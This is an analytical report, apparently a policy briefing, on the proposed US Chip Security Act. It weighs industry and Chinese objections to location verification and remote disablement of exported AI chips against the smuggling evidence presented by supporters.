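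As one example, Flynn objects that "the latest version" of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean telling the US government what customers were computing. Those words appear in the May 2025 bills, but the July 2025 draft removed that item. Unless a text circulating before the March 2026 vote had restored it, Flynn's example was out of date.

The associations have said least about cost. Neuffer calls the features "complex, costly, and unproven", and the July 2025 letter warned of steep costs and possible harm to the chips' performance, but neither gives a figure. The only official estimate is the Congressional Budget Office's upper limit on the cost of the duty to supply information.

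How much each objection weighs depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses.

| Objection | Location signal from the chip | Audits or company statements | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Nvidia reportedly considers it achievable, but isolated sites could not answer | Nvidia already visits customers' sites | No known prototype of the licensing circuits |
| Security | Attackers might learn where sensitive chips are | The chip gains no new function to attack | Attackers might stop chips in use |
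| Trust | Buyers might regard the chip as a US tracking device | Buyers would know that Washington may keep a record of their chips | Buyers would need a foreign government's continued permission |
| Cost | Software, support and follow-up when chips fail to answer | Staff time at every site | New circuits and years of development |

The case is strongest against remote disablement and weakest against audits, to which only the objections about trust and cost apply with much force. The associations still oppose a bill that allows audits, so presumably they either expect the Commerce Department to demand more or object to the duty itself.

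### Other chipmakers and the cloud companies

No other large chipmaker has published anything like Reber's post. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, has acted mostly out of public view. Politico reported on 29 September 2026 that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, hoping that the administration would persuade lawmakers to remove chip-export provisions from the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), which summarises the Politico story, says the provisions included the AI Overwatch Act and "proposed modifications to the Chip Security Act". That phrase does not make clear whether AMD opposes location checks as such or only some changes to the bill. According to Mills, both companies argue that cutting China off from American chips would speed up its efforts to make its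 own. That is an argument against sales bans and has little to do with the security of a location check.

Intel, Amazon, Microsoft and Google appear to have taken no public position of their own on the Act. They may be leaving the matter to trade associations. The large cloud companies may also have less to fear from it than Nvidia, since Commerce could accept their signed statements instead of a signal from the chip.

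Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, already tracks its in-house Tensor chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is similar to a location check, and it is evidence that a large operator finds such tracking useful. But it is weak evidence about a mandate, because Alphabet owns the chips and keeps the results.

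The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Congress about the defence bill in October 2026. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opens its list of objections with restrictions on stock buybacks and the government's rights to contractors' technical data, rather than chips.

### Commercial interests and lobbying

Chipmakers earn money from a chip whether or not a buyer later smuggles it. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable", according to CAIS Action Fund. Stricter checks could also make chipmakers lose lawful sales, if BIS refused more licences or buyers went elsewhere. NBC News reported in June 2026 that some semiconductor companies opposed the bill because they thought it would unduly restrict their sales abroad.

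Nvidia had a more immediate interest when Reber wrote, because it was hoping to resume halted H20 sales. Part of that effort was convincing Chinese buyers that the chip contained no hidden controls. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had recently said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt.

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It spent $1.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. Nvidia spent another $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.25 million in the second. Issue One, a political-reform group that published the second-quarter figure, put Microsoft's spending for that quarter at about $3 million and Alphabet's at $5.3 million. Nvidia therefore still spends less on lobbying than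 its biggest customers. These totals cover every subject each company lobbied on, so Nvidia's spending on the Chip Security Act cannot be determined from them.

Nvidia also has influence over the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has long sat on the association's board and helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on 1 December 2026. CBS put the effort at nearly $10.5 million and described its aim as preserving the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That aim is broader than defeating location checks, but Teter's role makes the association's statements poor independent confirmation of Nvidia's.

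None of this makes Reber's security argument wrong, because outside engineers don't have to trust Nvidia's motives to examine whether a disabling mechanism would be dangerous. The companies' interests matter more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how many customers have threatened to leave or how much a location check would cost to run. Chipmakers have the best information on both but have published very little of it.

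## The objections of Chinese regulators and other foreign buyers

Nvidia and the trade associations predicted that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips if Washington put controls in them. The most prominent complaint from the customers' side came from the Chinese government, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from using the chip. The regulator gave no evidence of a backdoor, but it correctly said that American lawmakers wanted location checks on exported chips. Buyers elsewhere have said much less in public. The few complaints from South-East Asia mostly concern lost Chinese customers and extra licensing work rather than tracking.

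### From the end of the sales ban to the summons

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2023. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

Many people in China doubted that they should want Nvidia's H20 chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter post that translates the regulator's statement, attributes some of this doubt to remarks by American officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. China's commerce ministry denied that it had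 asked the United States to lift its ban on H20 sales.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, posted a general warning on the social network WeChat. It said foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips, devices and software that could let them switch on a camera or collect data on command. The ministry suggested that people whose jobs involve handling secrets use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern.

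Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July, days after American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Stockholm. The timing makes a bargaining motive plausible, but no public evidence shows that the trade negotiators were involved in the summons.

### What the regulator alleged

The regulator was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and data security. In Geopolitechs' translation, its short statement made four points:

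1. Nvidia's computing chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues".
2. US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported advanced chips.
3. American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies "are already mature".
4. Nvidia had to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold to China and submit supporting materials.

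The CAC did not say who had exposed the security issues or which experts it meant. It also did not publicly list the materials it wanted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sought firmware source code, circuit designs or only a written assurance, which would give Chinese engineers nothing to check.

The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as its legal basis. Each lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk. A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely fines for the company at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious for Nvidia. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies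 became wary of buying them. The CAC did not announce a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

News outlets gave the sentence about American experts quite different meanings in English.

| Source | What it has the CAC claiming |
|---|---|
| Geopolitechs | Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies are mature |
| TRT World (2025) | Nvidia's chips have mature tracking and shutdown technologies |
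| A news report quoted in Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* | Nvidia's chips have location tracking and a remote-shutdown ability |
| Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) | The H20 has a backdoor because these technologies are built into it |

Geopolitechs' version leaves open whether anyone had put the technologies into a product. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, turned the sentence into an accusation about one particular chip. That reading goes further than the sentence does, but it has some basis, since the CAC then demanded an explanation of backdoors "in" the H20, as if it already knew of some.

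Chinese state media were more cautious in English. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) and CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) both say that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks", while Geopolitechs uses "exposed" instead of "alleged".

### What evidence there was

The CAC's statement and the coverage of it conflated three claims supported by very different evidence: that the H20 already contains tracking or shutdown functions, that engineers could build such functions, and that US law may soon require them.

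The CAC offered no support for its claim that the H20 already contains a backdoor, beyond the unexplained reference to exposed security issues. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology, said he doubted there was a deliberate backdoor because the announcement gave so little detail. A reader who quoted Triolo in a comment on Schneier's post added that a shutdown command would have to reach the chip somehow, and that a data centre can block radio signals and outside connections. Another reader argued that anyone who took the accusation seriously could grind down a sample H20 layer by layer and look for extra circuitry. China has laboratories able to attempt this and had plenty of H20s to take apart, but the CAC appears never to have published any findings.

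These arguments make some kinds of backdoor unlikely but don't rule out all of them. If the H20 had needed a regular licence from the United States, for example, chips in disconnected data centres would have stopped working and their owners would have noticed. A dormant firmware flaw triggered by a particular input would be much harder to find and would need no extra circuitry.

The tracking claim also has a small basis in fact because of ordinary security features. Nvidia's online attestation service can probably link an H20 to a network address, as it can an H100, since the two chips belong to the same generation. This happens only if the customer uses the service, and Nvidia's terms disclose it, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask what the White House meant by "existing" location verification features, since the Action Plan did not name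 any.

The claim that such functions are technically possible was right about location tracking, but it was premature to call shutdown technology "mature" in July 2025. Nvidia's staff had reportedly told Bill Foster that they could meet a tracking mandate, and Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence later in 2025. As for shutdown, Ansari found no working prototype of licensing circuits even in April 2026.

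The CAC's best-supported claim was the one about US law. Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to Foster's tracking proposal and the Action Plan as well. Cotton's bill would also have required a study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which gave some support to the worry about shutdown. None of this was evidence about H20s already in China, because the bill would have applied to future exports. It might not have covered the H20 at all, since Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under the performance limits that determine the bill's coverage.

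Geopolitechs saw the importance of this last claim at the time, noting that the CAC seemed to be acting mainly because of what the American government was planning. On that reading, the summons was partly a warning that if Washington required trackers, Nvidia could expect a formal review and might lose much of its Chinese market.

### Nvidia's denials

An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press the same day that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia sent a similar reply to the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*.

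The reply covers remote access and control, but the CAC had also raised tracking, and a chip could report its location without letting anyone access or control it remotely. Reber's blog post five days later went further by promising "no spyware". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) interpreted the post as an attempt to reassure both Chinese regulators and the public, and noted that Reber used to work on cybersecurity for the US government. That background may have made him less persuasive in Beijing.

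Chinese customers could not easily test the denial because Nvidia keeps most of its security firmware closed. Nvidia was asking them to trust it, as it asks all its customers to. But their government was hostile to the US government, and they had just watched American politicians propose using the chips against them.

### State media and the advice to buyers

Commentators in China took up the accusation at once, though some worded their comments carefully. In a 1 August article in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), experts described "zero tolerance" of backdoors and said the risks, "if validated", would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's business worldwide. One of them, Pan Helin, who sits on an advisory committee of China's industry ministry, called the summons normal international practice.

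Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, was blunter. It wrote on 10 August that the H20 was not advanced, environmentally friendly or safe, and that a hardware backdoor could make remote shutdown possible, Reuters reported. The environmental complaint has nothing to do with backdoors, which suggests that the writers wanted to put buyers off the chip for any reason that might work.

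*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 12 August 2025) cited unnamed people who said Chinese authorities had privately sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The advice was strongest for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

This pattern is consistent with real concern about security, because a backdoor does the most harm where the data is most sensitive. It also suited the government's wish for Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The two motives are hard to separate, and the Ministry of State Security's July warning had combined them by recommending domestic chips as protection against foreign backdoors. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a poor reception for AMD's chips as well, and attributes both companies' difficulties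 to Beijing's wariness of American control over the supply. The CAC's July statement had not mentioned AMD.

The notices came from officials, so they show what the Chinese government thought rather than what Chinese companies did. An internet company that bought fewer H20s after receiving a notice might have been worried about the chip's security or about defying the official who sent it.

### Trackers in server shipments

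On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in certain shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report gave Beijing a better example of American tracking than the H20. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but in one case they also put some inside the servers.

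Xinhua answered with a commentary that accused the United States of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game and behaving like a surveillance empire. Unlike the CAC's accusation, the commentary was based on a real American operation. But the trackers were separate devices that investigators added after manufacture, so they don't show whether Nvidia had built tracking into the H20. The investigators were also following goods they expected smugglers to divert, whereas the CAC had asked about chips Nvidia sold to China lawfully.

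The episode still weakens a chipmaker's assurances about tracking, because Nvidia can promise that its own chips contain no tracker but not that nobody will add one to the server on its way to the customer. Attestation would not reveal such a device either, because a GPU signs a statement about its own firmware and cannot inspect the rest of the server.

### The Chinese position in 2026

By 2026 Chinese officials were objecting to American chip policy mainly on economic grounds. In July, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned a reported plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the Senate's defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, who rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, and urged the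 United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology.

Liu's quoted statement does not mention tracking or backdoors, although one of the three bills was about tracking. His complaint would apply equally to a package without location checks. He may have thought the other two bills more damaging, since they would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

Foreign ministry spokespeople took a similar line that autumn:

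- On 9 November Guo Jiakun said that China's position on American chips was consistent and referred a question about a stockpile in Hong Kong to the "competent authorities", according to 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*.
- On 12 November Mao Ning objected to the "overstretching of the concept of national security", as Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) records. A reporter had asked her about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite US controls.
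- On 17 November Guo called a new US rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law on companies abroad. The rule requires export licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to 蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*.
- On 3 December Mao repeated that the position was consistent when a reporter asked about the closed hearing of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Congress, according to 新京报's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026).

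None of these answers addresses the CAC's accusation, which suggests that backdoors were no longer Beijing's main public complaint. The omission is not a retraction, though, because the reporters had asked about other things and the foreign ministry does not speak for the CAC.

In early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 is more powerful than the H20, and Washington had by then allowed Nvidia to sell it to China. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, according to unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The report attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

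That reason partly overlaps with the fear of remote disablement. A country that depends on American chips is vulnerable if Washington stops selling new ones, and more vulnerable if Washington can also disable those already installed. Removing every suspicion of a backdoor would address only the second danger, so Beijing would still have a reason to hold back the H200s.

Nvidia announced the compulsory use of Fleet Intelligence on 30 November. Chinese officials seem not to have reacted by 5 December, although the rule could have revived the accusation. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, cautions readers against mistaking the software for a GPS locator built into the GPU or a remote-shutdown system, which is close to Nvidia's own description. The rule matters to Chinese companies mainly when they rent chips from neoclouds abroad.

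### European and Gulf buyers

Americans have described the fears of other foreign buyers more often than those buyers have themselves. Reber and Mike Flynn may be right that controls would drive customers away, but both spoke for companies that sell the chips or build on them, so their predictions are much weaker evidence than a customer's own complaint.

European politicians have expressed a similar fear about other technology. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted helping to choose the F-35, an American fighter jet. He said he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to deactivate Denmark's weapons if it refused. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the jet had no kill switch.

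In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole. US sanctions were enough to cut a customer off from an American service without a backdoor. A European cloud company that relies on Nvidia for firmware updates and certificates could face similar pressure even if its chips had no disabling mechanism. It could probably keep running its existing chips for some time without Nvidia's help, but remote disablement would remove that option.

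Nvidia's new traceability rule should apply to European neoclouds such as Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, as well as to those in countries with a smuggling problem. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) reported that control of Nvidia's GPUs would now continue after they crossed the border. Neither Nebius nor Nscale seems to have complained in public.

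Buyers in the Gulf have accepted conditions in order to get chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. They may still worry about American control, but a company that needs Washington's approval for its next order has little reason to say so.

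### South-East Asian clouds and resellers

The clearest complaints from outside China come from companies doing business in South-East Asia, where Nvidia and the US government both tightened their rules in November 2026. The companies faced several new demands within a month:

- Cloud companies in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.
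- Nvidia told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*.
- The Commerce Department's new rule required licences for chips going to companies in four South-East Asian countries.
- Some sellers of Nvidia chips then refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, as CNBC reported according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

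Only the Fleet Intelligence requirement concerns where the chips are. A Malaysian neocloud that kept all its GPUs in Malaysia and rented a third of them to a Chinese company would pass every location check and satisfy Nvidia's 51% rule. The stricter sellers would still refuse to supply it, so it would have good reason to be angry in November 2026 even if it had no objection to Fleet Intelligence.

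*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction to the 51% rule: "It will definitely hurt business."

Richard Rudometkin runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based reseller that set up a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the government's rules put honest customers who had already passed background checks through "an entirely new layer of compliance" and could end up "vilifying an entire region". He did not yet know whether the rules would reduce his sales.

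Rudometkin was much less worried about Fleet Intelligence. If promising to install it would help his customers get approval for their chips, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He saw the licensing process as the burden and the location check as a possible way through the export controls. He is only one reseller, and an American one whose customers would have to run the software on their own servers, but he was speaking firsthand about new rules that affect his business.

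Neoclouds would still have reason to ask questions about the software. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data about each GPU's inventory, health and integrity, and estimates its location partly from communication delays, according to 林 (2026), in *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*, a Taiwanese news report. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any of this data outside an audit, or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to take part, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the US government, and foreign neoclouds might want to know which information he meant.

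The rule was less than a week old on 5 December, and Nvidia had not announced a start date. Many of the affected companies may not have worked out what the rule will cost them. Those that object may also prefer to do so privately, because they depend on Nvidia for their main product and on BIS for permission to receive it.

### Cloud tenants

The company that owns the chips has different interests from a cloud tenant, such as a hospital that uses confidential computing on rented GPUs for its patient records. No such tenant appears to have objected publicly to location checks. Critics who invoke the trust of "users" often do not say whether they mean tenants or owners.

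A location check should not worry such a hospital much. The hospital already knows roughly where its provider's data centre is, and may welcome proof that its records are in the country named in the contract. Fleet Intelligence also monitors how GPUs are running, which might reveal how heavily a tenant uses them, but this is much less intrusive than reading the records.

Remote disablement would be more serious for the hospital. If a government disabled a neocloud's chips because the owner had broken an export rule, the hospital's work would stop too, although the hospital had done nothing wrong and might not know who had supplied the chips. Confidential computing does not protect against this, because it does not guarantee that the machine will keep running.

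## The case for requiring location checks

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that the United States cannot enforce its export controls on AI chips without knowing where the chips are. They argue that paperwork has failed to stop diversion, and that a location check would expose missing chips without revealing what customers compute. They also expect BIS to approve more exports once it can verify where chips end up. Court records largely support their argument about paperwork. Their prediction about exports is much less certain, because no version of the bill requires BIS to approve any.

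### The smuggling cases

The biggest public case involves servers from Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers and falsely claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

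The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but they did not say how much went there in total. Supporters tend to quote the larger figure. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, for example, refers to "the $2.5 billion made from smuggled chip sales", but prosecutors gave that sum as the value of the company's purchases.

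To deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, the accused allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

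Other prosecutions involve smaller sums. In the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors have charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California company EarthMade Computer. Lui allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about their destinations, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

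The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) cites another case, from March 2026, involving 600 chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 per chip. The "chips" were probably servers, since EarthMade allegedly paid about $281,000 for each complete server in one order. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says the three defendants allegedly sought the hardware for shipment through Thailand, but does not establish that any of it reached China.

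| Case | Sum | Status | What a signed location check might have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw and Chang charged | Replicas unable to answer |
| EarthMade | More than $300 million | Lui charged | Servers missing from their declared destinations |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged | Perhaps nothing, if the check covered only lawful exports |
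| Thailand scheme | $170 million | Three people charged | Servers missing from Thailand, if the defendants ever obtained them |

Operation Gatekeeper shows a weakness in the supporters' case. The smugglers used straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer, and apparently shipped the chips out of the United States themselves. Chips smuggled this way bypass the exporters who would set up a location check. Nvidia could address this by also putting the check in chips sold in the United States, but the Act does not require that.

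Some of the evidence supporters cite has little to do with location. FDD Action points to chips made by TSMC that were found inside a Huawei processor. A location check on Nvidia's exported GPUs would not have detected them.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

Prosecutors can count only the smuggling they find, so the total has to be estimated. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a higher estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

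In the same article, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a report on location checks at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tells Tavenner that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. He says these set a minimum for the total amount of smuggling, and researchers have to model the rest. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling they assume is hidden. If investigators had found $1 billion in smuggled chips, the total would be $2 billion if half of all smuggling went undetected, but $10 billion if 90% did.

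Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the agency catches significant smuggling but worries that this is "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026). Cotton and Huizenga, the bill's two lead sponsors, sent this letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. They asked him to start requiring "technical anti-diversion solutions" without waiting for Congress, so they presumably believe that Commerce already has the power to do so.

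Feldgoise also explains why paperwork is so easy to defeat. A GPU may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. The designer may know only the first buyer. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, where American police have less chance to intervene.

### What a check would reveal

Supporters expect location checks to help investigators decide where to look, not to physically stop smuggled shipments. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He argued that with location checks, BIS could separate the chips that are very likely where they should be from those that deserve investigation.

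Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has bought 10,000 GPUs, and location checks confirm that 9,000 are in Malaysia but get no response from the other 1,000. BIS can then ask the company about those 1,000. The company might have switched them off for repairs, so the missing responses don't prove smuggling, but they give an inspector a list of serial numbers and a reason to visit. Today, the inspector might have little evidence for choosing which data centre to visit.

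The replicas in the Super Micro case are the best argument for a signal from the chip itself. Anyone can move a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer, but a replica has no root of trust and cannot sign a reply with the missing GPU's private key. Repeated checks would also help against people who move chips after an inspection. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (American Security Fund and GeoComply, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips this way. According to the report, data centres outside China installed the chips, server companies inspected them, and someone then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China.

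Neither example supports the weaker options in the bill. Commerce could still accept periodic audits, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared their replicas for an audit. In more than 10 million scenarios simulated by CSET's researchers, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. He says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

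A ping to check a chip's location would not need access to the customer's data or models. CAIS Action Fund compares it to monitoring a GPU's temperature, which runs separately from the work on the chip. This part of the case is strong because a timing measurement contains no customer data, such as a hospital's patient records.

However, the group goes too far in saying that the Act "does not permit government surveillance". Although the group says that companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, Commerce could still keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Customers' computations would remain private.

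### Replies to the chipmakers

CAIS Action Fund answers Nvidia's slogan about kill switches by saying it does not want them either. It points out that a ping cannot slow or stop a chip, even one that has moved to a forbidden country. That is a good answer to most of David Reber's blog post, whose examples concern hardware that can shut a chip down. But the group is wrong that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, since the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them.

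CAIS Action Fund rejects Reber's comparison with the Clipper chip for similar reasons. The Clipper chip needed new hardware, used a secret algorithm, and was meant to let police read private messages. A location check could be added by a software update and would not read messages. The comparison still partly holds for a buyer who objects to any American access, but the two systems would give the government very different powers.

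Supporters also argue that chips already send out far more revealing information. Data-centre operators monitor each GPU's power use, which might show when a company is training a model, and Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers. This makes it hard to argue that an approximate location is too sensitive to measure. But an operator that accepts this monitoring could still reasonably object to a mandatory check, because it collects most of the monitoring data for its own use, while the check could send the result to a chipmaker or to BIS.

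CAIS Action Fund complained that the trade associations demanded proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it. That complaint was fair in 2025, but Nvidia has since required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which should produce much of the experience that the associations said was missing.

The most serious accusation is that sellers profit from diversion and therefore prefer not to look for it. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that it could not track its products after sale, although Foster and independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology to do so was already in its chips. CAIS Action Fund says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have since reportedly found gaps in the company's checks on buyers.

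All this shows that Nvidia had a motive to ignore smuggling, but not that it knowingly sold to smugglers. Even in the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder but describe the company's compliance team as a victim of the deception. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company was not adopting tracking voluntarily, according to Newsroom America.

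### Whether checks would allow more exports

CAIS Action Fund argues that as long as BIS cannot verify where chips are, it must either restrict sales to whole regions, which punishes honest buyers and encourages them to consider Chinese chips, or approve sales freely and accept more smuggling. Location checks would let BIS treat buyers differently based on whether their chips stay put. The original bill's opening clauses also describe supplying allies with advanced computing as an American interest.

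Six companies took this argument further in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. They said that verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They also called the requirements "technically feasible" and "strategically necessary". NBC News noted that the signatories, which included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably benefit from a mandate.

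GeoComply, which checks users' locations for clients such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel, has a commercial interest in the Act. In a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, it predicts that location verification would probably become the main way to comply, which would create a market for the kind of service GeoComply sells. The paper also cites financial sanctions as a precedent, since the US Treasury recommends that companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. The precedent shows that such checks can work as regulation, but a bank controls access to its own service, while a chipmaker would be checking equipment it has already sold.

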